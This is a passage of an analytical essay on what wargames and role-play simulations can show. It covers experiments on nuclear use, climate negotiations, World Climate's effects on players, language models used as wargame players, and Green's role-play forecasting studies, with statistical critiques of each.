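| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams that could hack the neighbour used them. Vulnerable teams mostly held back, some because they doubted their own weapons would work. But some responded to the threat by authorizing junior commanders or automatic systems to launch, which raises the risk of an accident.

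The article gives percentages without significance tests, but a rough check is possible. The teams in Thailand played only the first scenario, which leaves perhaps 27 teams in each condition for the second. On that assumption, nine of 54 teams with the hacking tool used nuclear weapons, against none of 54 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand. The difference in nuclear alerts is much less certain, since chance would produce one that large about one time in six.

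Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. The explanations in the response plans fit this conclusion, since 39 of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces included the hacking tool. But the researchers deliberately described a tool far more effective than a real one is likely to be, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about actual cyber weapons.

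### Why teams count, and what that costs

Although 580 people played, the experiment has 115 observations, because each team of about five produced one plan. That plan may owe more to one persuasive member than to the rest of the team. In one team, the other players overruled and "impeached" a head of state who wanted to use nuclear weapons. The surveys that players filled in alone are not independent either, because teammates had just heard the same arguments. Counting every player separately would therefore overstate the amount of evidence.

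This makes experiments with teams expensive. Suppose researchers expect some piece of information to raise the share of teams that choose an action from 20% to 50%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power of the test), and they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level). The standard formula for the number of teams needed on each side is:

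n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.41 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 36

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no choices vary between teams by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the effect. With 36 teams on each side and five players per team, the experiment needs 360 people.

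A rise from 20% to 50% is a big effect. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% requires about 290 teams per condition, or 2,900 players in total. Schneider and colleagues had about 29 teams per condition, too few to detect even the larger rise unless they combined conditions, as the rough check above did. RAND's hundreds of AI exercises would be enough to detect a large effect if the sessions had shared one scenario and randomly varied one feature of it.

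### SIGNAL: hundreds of games without a facilitator

One way to cut the cost is to let software run the session. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL, an online game for three players, to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons produce a small, precise explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Some strategists think they strengthen deterrence because a threat to use them is believable, while others think they tempt leaders to use nuclear weapons.

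The players, some recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, control the invented countries Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. They earn points for building, for holding resources and for not losing territory. In each round they lay action cards face down and place tokens on the map to signal where they might act, while negotiating in a chat window. They then take turns carrying out or abandoning the actions. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only large nuclear weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones.

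The tailored weapons made almost no difference. Converted into percentages, the published estimates imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games with or without them. But the uncertainty is wide even with 425 games. If the rate without tailored weapons is taken to be 73%, the data are compatible with a rate from about 64% to about 81% with them.

Reddie and Goldblum also put similar crises to 208 people in a written survey. About a third of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only large weapons, and roughly six in ten did when they also had tailored ones. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and faced no retaliation. When the researchers counted only people who ranked a nuclear option first, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

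They add that in both settings players turned to tailored weapons in place of large ones. The survey supports this, but the drop in the use of large weapons in the game could easily have been due to chance.

SIGNAL also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong unit of analysis. The article reports the effect on nuclear use by game and, as a check, by player. Both estimates are 0.021, but the standard error (the measure of uncertainty) falls from 0.218 to 0.154. It shrinks by a factor of the square root of two, as it would if each game were counted twice, once for each nuclear-armed player. Analyzing by player did no harm here because the effect is so close to zero, but with a larger estimate it could make a chance difference look like a real effect.

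Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, while teams in the International Crisis Wargame used them in 9% of second scenarios. Letchford and colleagues attached no special penalty to nuclear use so that players would have to create their own norms, and a strike costs about as much as any other attack. The teams in Schneider and colleagues' game were mostly professionals who had to defend a plan to their peers, and no one kept score. Neither percentage can be used to estimate what governments would do. Experimenters usually answer that they care about the difference between conditions, not the overall level. The survey weakens that answer, because the difference itself changed when the same question was asked in a questionnaire instead of a game.

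### Two ways to negotiate about the climate

The third experiment tested rules for international talks. Under the Paris agreement, countries share a goal but each decides its own contribution. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed that they instead negotiate one carbon price for everyone, so that a country pushing for a higher price knows the others will have to pay it too.

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, ran a negotiation game as an experiment with student clubs that simulate United Nations conferences. At each of six universities in Germany and Switzerland, they randomly divided twenty delegates between two committees representing the same ten countries. One committee negotiated as countries did in Paris, and the other negotiated a uniform carbon price. The delegates had prepared for almost eight hours on average, and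 the talks lasted a day.

The carbon-price committees cut emissions by about 20% on average from 2030 to 2050, and the Paris-style committees by about 5%. That difference was not statistically significant, though the difference for 2050 alone was. The researchers had expected a binding price to deter countries, so they were surprised that 93% of delegations supported the carbon-price resolutions and only 80% the Paris-style ones. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia realized that a high price elsewhere would hurt their oil and gas exports even if they stayed out, so they offered their votes in exchange for a lower price.

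The significance test for this second result treats 120 national votes as separate observations, but ten delegates who have bargained with each other all day do not vote independently. The experiment really has six observations, one for each pair of committees. A simple two-sided test based only on which committee in each pair did better would reach the 5% level only if all six pairs differed in the same direction.

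A scoring rule may also have widened the gap in emissions. It assigned a 40% rise in emissions to any country that voted against a resolution, although real governments that reject a treaty sometimes cut emissions anyway. The American delegates in the Paris-style committees voted no in five of six conferences.

### Does control remove what makes games useful?

Experimenters have reason to prevent the unforeseen moves that Schelling valued, because improvised moves make runs harder to compare. Schneider and colleagues left out the opponent, and nothing a team did in the first scenario affected the second. Strictly speaking, their wargame is a tabletop exercise, like Robot Insurgency.

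Letchford and colleagues present experimental games as a complement to older, exploratory ones. Intelligence Rising has produced a good candidate for an experiment, since its players' refusal to delay a transformative AI may only reflect the approaching end of the game. A designer could tell half the groups, chosen at random, that play will continue past that point. With 36 groups in each half, this would require 72 four-hour games, and the facilitators ran 43 in almost four years.

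Reddie and Goldblum faced a similar problem, since SIGNAL's players know which round is the last and need not fear retaliation after it. They dealt with it more simply, by repeating the analysis without that round. The estimated effect of tailored weapons grew but was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Players can still surprise researchers in a controlled game. SIGNAL's players invented promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and extended nuclear protection to the Orange side or broke alliances when it suited them. In the International Crisis Wargame, more than 30% of the teams without cyber access to the neighbour's command system still included a cyberattack on it in their second plan. This made the experimental conditions less distinct, but it also showed the researchers how much faith players had in cyber weapons before anyone had described one to them.

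### Students, officials and real crises

In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a 2019 letter in *Science*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues doubt that ordinary players can stand in for senior officials. Reddie and Goldblum reply by citing the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence that elites and the public behave differently. They also cite their own data, in which education and professional background made only a negligible difference to overall nuclear use. But even players who report having worked in national security are in a very different position from a head of government.

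Hofmann and colleagues have a different kind of evidence. Most of the pledges in their Paris-style committees were close to those real governments had made, so the students evidently knew their countries' positions. But the match doesn't show whether they would respond to a new set of rules as those governments would, which was the question the experiment was about.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that games are closer to real decisions than surveys are, because players are more immersed, argue with each other, face consequences and can include people with experience of government. There is some evidence that players are more immersed. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same crisis to online players and survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of the respondents.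 Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, accepts that games may be better than surveys but doubts that this is enough, since no designer can reproduce the stress of a decision that may kill millions.

The Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, holds that wargames can explain why an outcome occurred but do not predict what will happen. Tecott replies that to show a factor makes a choice more likely is to make a probabilistic prediction. She seems to be right. If the hacking tool emboldened teams for reasons that would also influence a real cabinet, then real cabinets with such tools are more dangerous; otherwise, the result applies only to games.

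### Language models as players

Software players would remove the cost of recruiting people. Snow Globe, a system built by In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, uses language models to play open-ended wargames and can repeat a fully automated game many times. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people each worked with an AI assistant. Three-quarters of those who answered the survey, probably three people out of four since only six played, said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

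The more important finding for experimenters was that a small model, Mistral 7B, kept drifting towards diplomacy in tests even when its instructions gave it a different character, while the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. An experimenter who had used only one of them might have mistaken the model's own tendency for an effect of the scenario. Both models were old by the end of 2026, and current ones may have other tendencies.

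A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, is therefore to calibrate AI players before relying on them, by running the same experiment with people and with models and checking whether both respond to the same change in the same way. People still have to be recruited at least once for every kind of scenario. Calibrated models could then help designers find faults in the rules or choose which conditions to test with people. They cannot show whether people learn anything from playing, because automated games do not prepare any officials for a crisis.

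## The view that games teach and motivate people better than information does

Schelling and the experimenters run games to find things out, but many organisers run them to change the players. These organisers think a minister who reads that a pandemic could kill millions will probably put the report aside because she has never lived through anything like it, and that a game is the closest she can safely come to that experience. There is better evidence that information fails to motivate people than that simulated experience succeeds.

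### What facts fail to do

The criticism targets the information deficit model, the idea that people reject a technology or neglect a risk because they lack knowledge, and that experts should therefore supply it. According to *Genomics?*, an article on how people interpret the names of technologies, a 1985 report, *The Public Understanding of Science*, blamed negative attitudes to science on a lack of understanding and expected education to correct them.

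Most researchers in science communication now reject the idea that informing people is enough to change their attitudes. According to *Scientists' Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement*, knowledge is rarely the main driver of attitudes to climate change, new technologies or vaccination. Feelings matter more, including whether people trust the decision-makers and think they share their values. *Mapping mental models of science communication* adds that knowledge may even polarise opinion. Facts don't easily change behaviour either. Environmental agencies widely promote tools that tell people the size of their carbon footprint, but when *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compared many strategies in one trial, this kind of feedback did not change what people did.

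Information still has some value. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) argues against the deficit model, but it also cites research showing that people who know more about the causes and effects of climate change worry more about it.

### Learning about a risk by living with it

Research on how people learn from experience supports games less than their advocates tend to assume. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) compares people who learn about a risk from a description, such as a warning or a statistic, with people who learn from what happens to them. In a typical experiment, people choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most take the sure loss when they are told the odds, but most prefer the gamble when they have to discover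 the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results. Across many experiments with one safe and one risky option, choices differ between the two ways of learning by about 19 percentage points on average.

People who only read about a rare disaster tend to give it too much weight, while people who rely on experience tend to give it too little, partly because they may never have experienced one. If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing it at least once in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a vaccine causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children, a particular doctor will probably never see one, because it would take 3,466 injections to have an even chance. A town with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year has an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one.

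By itself, this suggests that someone who knows nuclear war only from books should fear it too much. The case for games depends on a further finding, that experience usually outweighs description when people have both. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to move. Hertwig and Wulff model a resident's view with Laplace's rule of succession, under which a person who has seen n quiet days and no eruptions puts the chance of another quiet day at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After twenty years, or about 7,300 quiet days, that chance is more than 99.9%. Residents weigh the warnings against this experience, and a game could add one day with an eruption to it.

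A single bad experience can have a large effect. Hertwig and Wulff mention that South Korea responded forcefully to Covid-19, probably because an outbreak of a related virus had caught its government unprepared in 2015. By contrast, they note that most South Koreans are unconcerned by North Korean missile tests, having lived through well over a hundred. But they leave open how far second-hand experience has the same effect as first-hand experience. Even the effect of first-hand experience fades over time. A study of 1,300 settlements found that people moved to safer ground after a major flood, but that the second generation gradually moved back towards the river.

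Some simulations improve people's judgement. Students who drew possible investment returns one at a time from a distribution based on past data estimated the chance of a loss more accurately than students who read a description. In South Africa, a game in which people tried to roll nine sixes at once corrected their beliefs about the odds of winning the national lottery. Both simulations show outcomes as often as they really occur, whereas an exercise about a pandemic or a rogue AI shows the disaster every time. Players may therefore overestimate its likelihood, since people who merely imagine an event, such as being arrested for armed robbery, later rate it as more likely.

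Hertwig and Wulff say that this research has nothing to offer where nobody has experience and nobody can calculate the odds. Loss of control over AI is close to that case.

### Does a game bring the danger closer?

People may also neglect large risks because of psychological distance, which means that a danger seems far away in time or place, threatens other people, or may never happen. *Cognition in Climate Change* (2025) counts this distance among the main barriers to climate action. If that is right, a game helps by having players respond to a flood in their own country as if it were happening that day.

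This explanation rests on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. It gives effect sizes as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of 0.2 is usually called small and one of 0.8 large. The effect of distance in time was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in an earlier experiment. The effect of distance in place was 0.04, down from 0.55. The effect of likelihood, which matters most for disasters that may never happen, was 0.03.

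Defenders of the theory dispute the result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes it to inattentive participants, translations that changed the meaning of the materials, and confusing or weak ways of making things seem distant. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect.

Even if the theory holds up, it could be of little use to a game designer. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the research and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead to action. The best opposing evidence comes from a trial with 59,440 participants in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). As *Enhancing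 climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* notes, an attempt to make climate change feel closer was the most effective of the eleven interventions at raising belief that it threatens society. However, this result concerns belief, and the dispute is mainly about action.

### A session of World Climate

World Climate, a game about United Nations climate talks, is meant to provide the missing experience. Climate Interactive, an American nonprofit, developed it with the MIT Sloan School of Management and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018.

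The *Facilitator's Guide* (Jones, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) recommends three hours for the game, with the last hour for debriefing. The facilitator plays the UN Secretary-General or the head of the UN climate secretariat. The players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, Other Developed Countries and Other Developing Countries. Rich delegations sit at tables with flowers and snacks. Poorer ones get chairs, and the Other Developing Countries sit on the floor. For diverse groups, the guide advises giving people roles far from their own lives. At one business school, mostly Indian and Chinese students played the United States while North Americans and Europeans sat on the floor.

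Each delegation receives a two-page briefing memo on its emissions, its negotiating goals, public opinion at home, the damage it can expect and its opportunities to act. The memo does not tell players what to pledge. They have to choose:

- the year in which their emissions will stop growing, if ever
- the year in which emissions will start to fall, and by what percentage a year
- how much effort to put into protecting and planting forests, on a scale from 0 to 100
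- what to pay into, or ask from, a climate fund with a target of $100 billion a year.

After perhaps twenty minutes of bargaining, a speaker for each delegation has two minutes to announce and defend its pledge. Before showing any result, the facilitator asks everyone to write down how much warming they think the pledges will lead to by 2100. The facilitator then enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that reproduces the historical record since 1850 and runs in about a second. This is done slowly, one delegation at a time, so that players can watch each pledge lower the temperature curve a little and see that none is enough alone.

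According to Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first round always falls short of the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Typical first pledges lead to about 3.3°C, which often surprises the players. The facilitator may then drape a blue tarpaulin over the delegates on the floor to represent the rising sea.

Many players do not understand why the temperature goes on rising after they have stopped emissions from growing. The facilitator explains with a bathtub. Emissions are the tap, the carbon dioxide that oceans and plants absorb is the drain, and the water level is the amount in the air:

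yearly change in the level = emissions − absorption

Emissions are about twice absorption. If emissions are 2 units a year and absorption is 1, the level rises by 1 unit a year. Freezing emissions at 2 keeps the level rising at the same rate, and cutting them to 1.5 only halves that rate. The level stops rising only when emissions equal absorption. That requires cutting emissions by more than half, because the oceans and plants absorb less once the level stops rising. Jones and colleagues put the necessary cut at more than 80%.

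The delegations then negotiate again with this in mind, and a third time if the schedule allows. The players on the floor often think they have no power until the facilitator shows them that most future emissions will come from developing countries, so rich countries cannot reach the goal without them. If some groups still end above 3.5°C, the facilitator steps out of role and asks for further cuts until the model shows 2°C, so the players always see a successful outcome.

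For the debriefing, the facilitator changes into informal clothes and mixes up the groups. Players first tell a neighbour how they felt in their role. Then they compare the game with the real negotiations and discuss what they learned about the climate, cooperation and fairness. This kind of reflection is a stage in educational theorist David Kolb's learning cycle. Next the facilitator asks what gives them hope, and may offer examples such as the end of apartheid. Finally, the facilitator asks what part each player wants to play in dealing with climate change. Under the guide, facilitators hand out the closing survey as this discussion ends.

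Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation Resources* now include a team of American "pro-climate interests" in place of the federal delegation, which no longer attends the real talks.

### What changed between the two surveys

Rooney-Varga and colleagues studied 39 sessions between September 2015 and October 2017, with 2,042 participants. They count eight nations, though nine appear in their list of sessions. The players ranged from eleven-year-old schoolchildren to retirees, and included executives, teachers and climate professionals. They answered the same questions shortly before and after the session, and the researchers converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1.

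| What the survey measured | Before | After | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (worry, fear, anger and similar feelings) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge of the impacts of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding of how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Knowledge that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

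The average urgency score rose by 0.05 and the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation) was 0.13, so d = 0.05 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.38. If a player in the middle of the group had gained the average amount while everyone else's score stayed the same, that player would have passed about 15% of the others. On a question with five possible answers, 0.05 is a fifth of one step, the same average gain as if one player in five had moved up a step and the rest had not moved.

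These effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used paired tests, which compare each person's first and second answers, so they needed both surveys from each participant. Of the 2,042 participants, 75% filled in the first survey and 62% the second. After the researchers removed people whose forms they could not match, who had played before or who had skipped more than a fifth of the questions, 858 people (42%) remained. In a Miami session with 200 participants, only 12% had usable surveys.

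The people who completed both surveys already knew more about the impacts of climate change and were more willing to act than those who completed only the first. The researchers found similar gains in sessions with high and low response rates, which is reassuring, but they could not find out what the players who left without completing the second survey thought of the game.

The published test result also allows a rough estimate of how many players did not gain a sense of urgency. The test statistic for urgency was 13.85 with 858 people. Dividing it by the square root of 858 gives 0.47, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the players felt no more urgency after the game than before.

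Players who started with the least urgency gained the most. In the lowest third, the average urgency score rose from 0.59 to 0.69 (d = 0.86), while in the top third it did not rise. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people who are already alarmed have little room to become more so. Some of the difference would have appeared without the game, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to their normal level the next time.

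The bathtub result is the most impressive one for teaching, because players had to answer a question correctly and enthusiasm alone was not enough. The share who answered correctly rose from a third to a half, but half the players still got it wrong shortly after an exercise designed to teach it.

### Urgency, knowledge and the wish to act

Rooney-Varga and colleagues then tested which gains were linked. Players whose sense of urgency grew more also had larger gains in intent to act, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34. Other things being equal, a player whose gain in urgency was one standard deviation above average tended to have a gain in intent 0.34 standard deviations above average. The coefficient for hope was 0.19, and gains in knowledge had no statistically significant link with intent. Players' desire to learn more was also linked to urgency and hope, but not significantly to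 knowledge. The researchers take this as evidence against the deficit model.

The result fits their theory, but it has two other possible explanations. Players rated their own urgency and intent on the same form at the same moment, so an earnest mood would raise both ratings but would not help with the bathtub question. Knowledge may also affect intent through urgency. Players who learned more about the impacts did gain more urgency (0.28), and a calculation that holds urgency constant hides any effect that knowledge has by that route. Telling people what a warmer world would be like may therefore help motivate them, even though knowledge of the impacts shows no separate link with intent.

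One undergraduate wrote afterwards, "I was surprised how angry I became." The researchers suspect that players accept frightening results more readily when their own decisions produced them than when a speaker presents them. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Players who distrust regulation

In the United States, people who favour free markets are more likely to deny climate change, so the researchers looked separately at the 162 American players who opposed government regulation of the market. These players started lower and gained at least as much as the rest. The share who knew that humans cause climate change rose from 65% to 83%, and urgency rose from 0.70 to 0.77. The effect size for urgency is d = 0.62 in the article's text but 0.50 in its table, and the table's figure matches the printed averages.

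The researchers report that after the game these players no longer differed significantly from supporters of regulation, which overstates the result somewhat. Because they ran 104 tests, they counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than about once in 2,000 times (0.05 ÷ 104). This guards against false discoveries but makes it easy to conclude that two groups have become alike. The gap in urgency had halved, but the remaining difference, 0.80 against 0.77, would have counted as significant by the usual standard.

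A later study of 2,080 American participants, *Building consensus for ambitious climate action*, found larger gains among people who value individual freedom and clear social hierarchies than among those who value equality and interdependence. It also found that the first group's values had moved towards the second's. This shift took place in one afternoon, so it may mean that the game had a strong effect, or that players gave the answers that seemed to fit the session.

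### What the 2018 study leaves open

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that games work better than information. Players saw slides on climate science, read a memo, heard the bathtub explanation and discussed hope and personal commitment, and any of these might have produced the gains without the role-play. Answering the first survey might also have primed them, as Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest comparing the game with traditional teaching, which earlier research leads them to expect would do worse.

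These studies measured change within minutes or days of play, and they recorded what players intended to do rather than what they did. Later follow-up studies of climate simulations examined players' actions. A survey that follows a conversation about what each person will do for the climate also encourages people to answer that they will do more.

The evaluators were closely involved with the game. Five of the study's nine authors had helped write the facilitator's guide, and members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. Gains in hope were larger when the core team ran the session, but the other gains did not depend on the facilitator's training. The researchers published their full data, so anyone can check the calculations.

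Even if a controlled study confirmed these gains, it would not show that exercises on nuclear war or AI teach players accurately about the danger. In World Climate, players are alarmed by a temperature calculated from their pledges using well-tested physics. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator and dice rolls determine whether the new AI is safe. Such an exercise could create just as much urgency if its designers were wrong about the danger.

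## The view that games mislead

If an exercise alarms people whether or not its designers are right about the danger, it can teach them something false. Robert Levine, an economist at RAND, raised this problem in 1964, when his colleagues had been running crisis games for about ten years. He knew the games at first hand, and the acknowledgements for *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) list him among the people who took part. Averch and Lavin judged that such games cost little compared with other research methods.

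Levine, Schelling and William Jones debated the matter in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues still mattered.

Levine objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". Their scenarios differ greatly from present events, and the players do not share the characteristics of the people they imitate. He thought this made games a poor source even of hypotheses, which are the least that defenders of gaming claim for it. He also thought that players come to see a plausible scenario as a probable one. If someone writes up a game in language that could be read as a confirmed policy conclusion, he saw "a substantial chance that it will be so read".

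Jones answered the point about history by arguing that a designer can start from current news and add only future equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to last until 1970, and both did. He admitted that the method was imperfect but thought others, such as refighting the last war, were worse. His answer suits long-running conflicts better than it suits an engineered virus or a rogue AI, because those scenarios depend mostly on new technology.

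Schelling replied that a game can show how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a picture can't judge how hard it is to find, because she knows where it is, so she has to show the picture to somebody else. The same goes for a signal such as the blockade of Cuba. This is a good reply, but it depends on who plays the game. An American playing a Soviet general may understand a signal that a real Soviet general would miss.

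The sceptics' case consists of four arguments, and a game can survive some of them while failing others.

### Players risk nothing and seldom hold the office

A player who considers a nuclear strike in a game risks some embarrassment, while a real president would be risking her country and her family. The player might be bolder than a president because nobody will die, or more cautious because her colleagues are watching. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so researchers can't correct for the difference.

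The choice of players can also strongly affect a game's results. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the early 1950s, recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. The two divisions also disagreed about how to study nuclear war, so temperament may not explain the whole difference. Still, a sponsor who had seen only one division's results would have been misled about how people in general behave.

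The best test of this argument comes from outside defence. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, asked whether role-players with no stake in a conflict could predict how it really ended. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each he had a short description, a set of roles and a list of possible outcomes, one of which had happened. He compared three ways of choosing from the list:

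- Students read the material and picked the outcome they thought most likely.
- Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, did the same by e-mail. Green wrote to 558 of them and 21 took part.
- Groups of students acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and Green counted their decision as the forecast.

One of the conflicts was a strike by nurses whose employer had offered them a smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Two players represented management, two represented the union, and one was a mediator. They read their roles before the description of the dispute, put on name badges and negotiated. If they had not agreed after thirty minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Of 22 groups, 18 reached the same settlement as the real parties.

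Averaged over the six conflicts, role-play predictions were right 64% of the time, game theorists' predictions 37%, and those of students who only read the material 28%, compared with 27% for picking at random. J. Scott Armstrong, whose experiments had supplied much of the data, then objected to one case, in which a drug company's board decides about a dangerous product, because the other side was not in the room. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) leaves that case out, which lowers the game theorists' score to 28% but role-play's only to 61%.

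Some commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts that did not suit game theory. He therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgment for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gives these results for the combined set:

| Conflict | Chance | Students predicting | Game theorists | Students role-playing |
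|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance about her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
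| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be ½⁸, or 1 in 256.

This is a problem for the sceptics, because the students had nothing at stake and had never run a steel company or a country. Casting them more carefully made little difference. In eight of the steel groups, Green gave the chairman's role to self-declared "natural leaders" and the finance or planning role to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups predicted correctly, compared with five of the other nine. Accuracy seems to depend on having somebody argue back. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) recommend that forecasters have a group act out the conflict instead of trying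 to imagine the other side's position alone, and report 60% accuracy for such groups across nine conflicts.

The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises two of several criticisms of the tests. Bolton argued that a designer needs game theory to set up a good role-play. Wright suggested that the students did well because acting out a quarrel reminded them of quarrels they had lived through, while reading about a strike did not. If so, role-play should work worst for events that resemble nothing in the players' lives.

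Reviewers also suspected a demand effect, in which participants sensed what the experimenters hoped for and supplied it. Armstrong replied that people in experiments care more about looking good, and that the game theorists had the most reason to try hard because they had given their names. He is not neutral, since he and his colleagues ran the experiments that produced 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the first study, but he did ask for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. Green conceded that he had no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so he had tested game theorists rather than game theory. He also conceded that eight conflicts is a small sample and that he or others had written most of the lists of outcomes after the event.

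The lists are the main reason to be careful about applying these results to catastrophes. Someone had already reduced each conflict to a handful of possible endings, and a few people with clear interests then chose among them. Nobody can write such a list for the first loss of control over an AI system. But the lack of precedent is an even bigger problem for role-play's nearest competitor, in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that forecasters using that method were right 45% of the time.

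### Senior officials and the nuclear button

Students negotiating over pay face very different decisions from cabinet members with nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials took part. He deliberately chose officials because, although other scholars had questioned whether the American public objects to nuclear use, the public does not make the decision, as the Belfer Center noted in *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, its announcement of a talk he gave.

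Pauly found that the officials chose not to launch. They feared provoking nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, and thought conventional weapons would work better. The players were the right sort of people, which answers half of the sceptics' argument, but they still did not face a real missile.

The players' reasons for restraint suggest that games could mislead in either direction. Retaliation existed only in the game, so a real president would presumably fear it more, and the games may understate her restraint. The risk to players' reputations was partly real, because a player who destroyed Moscow would have to face the same colleagues the next day. That pressure could make officials look more careful in play than they would be in a bunker with ten minutes to decide and a radar screen that might be wrong.

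The historical record is consistent with the games. Ludvik (2019) writes in *Article Review 120* that the answer to the question in Pauly's title has been an almost unqualified no. But the absence of nuclear use since 1945 could also mean that leaders were merely lucky in the crises they faced. Pauly's study is good evidence of how officials reasoned when they had time to explain themselves, but much weaker evidence of how they would reason in the worst hour of a real crisis.

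The argument about stakes is a weak objection to using games for teaching. Training is supposed to let people fail without hurting anyone, and a junior official who knows she is not the president can still learn what a president will ask her for.

### One run is one path among many

A crisis can unfold in many ways, and a single playthrough of a game shows only one of them. If a different player had been out sick, a blockade might have ended in a treaty. An after-action report may therefore give reasons for an outcome that was due to chance.

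Repeating the game removed most of the luck from Green's results. A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time, but the most common outcome among all the groups that played a conflict, at least ten for each, was right in seven conflicts out of eight.

In the eighth conflict, the artists' protest, only 29% of groups reached the real outcome, in which the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. More groups settled on a milder version of it. When most groups share a mistaken idea of how a government behaves, running more of them does not correct the mistake and makes it look well established.

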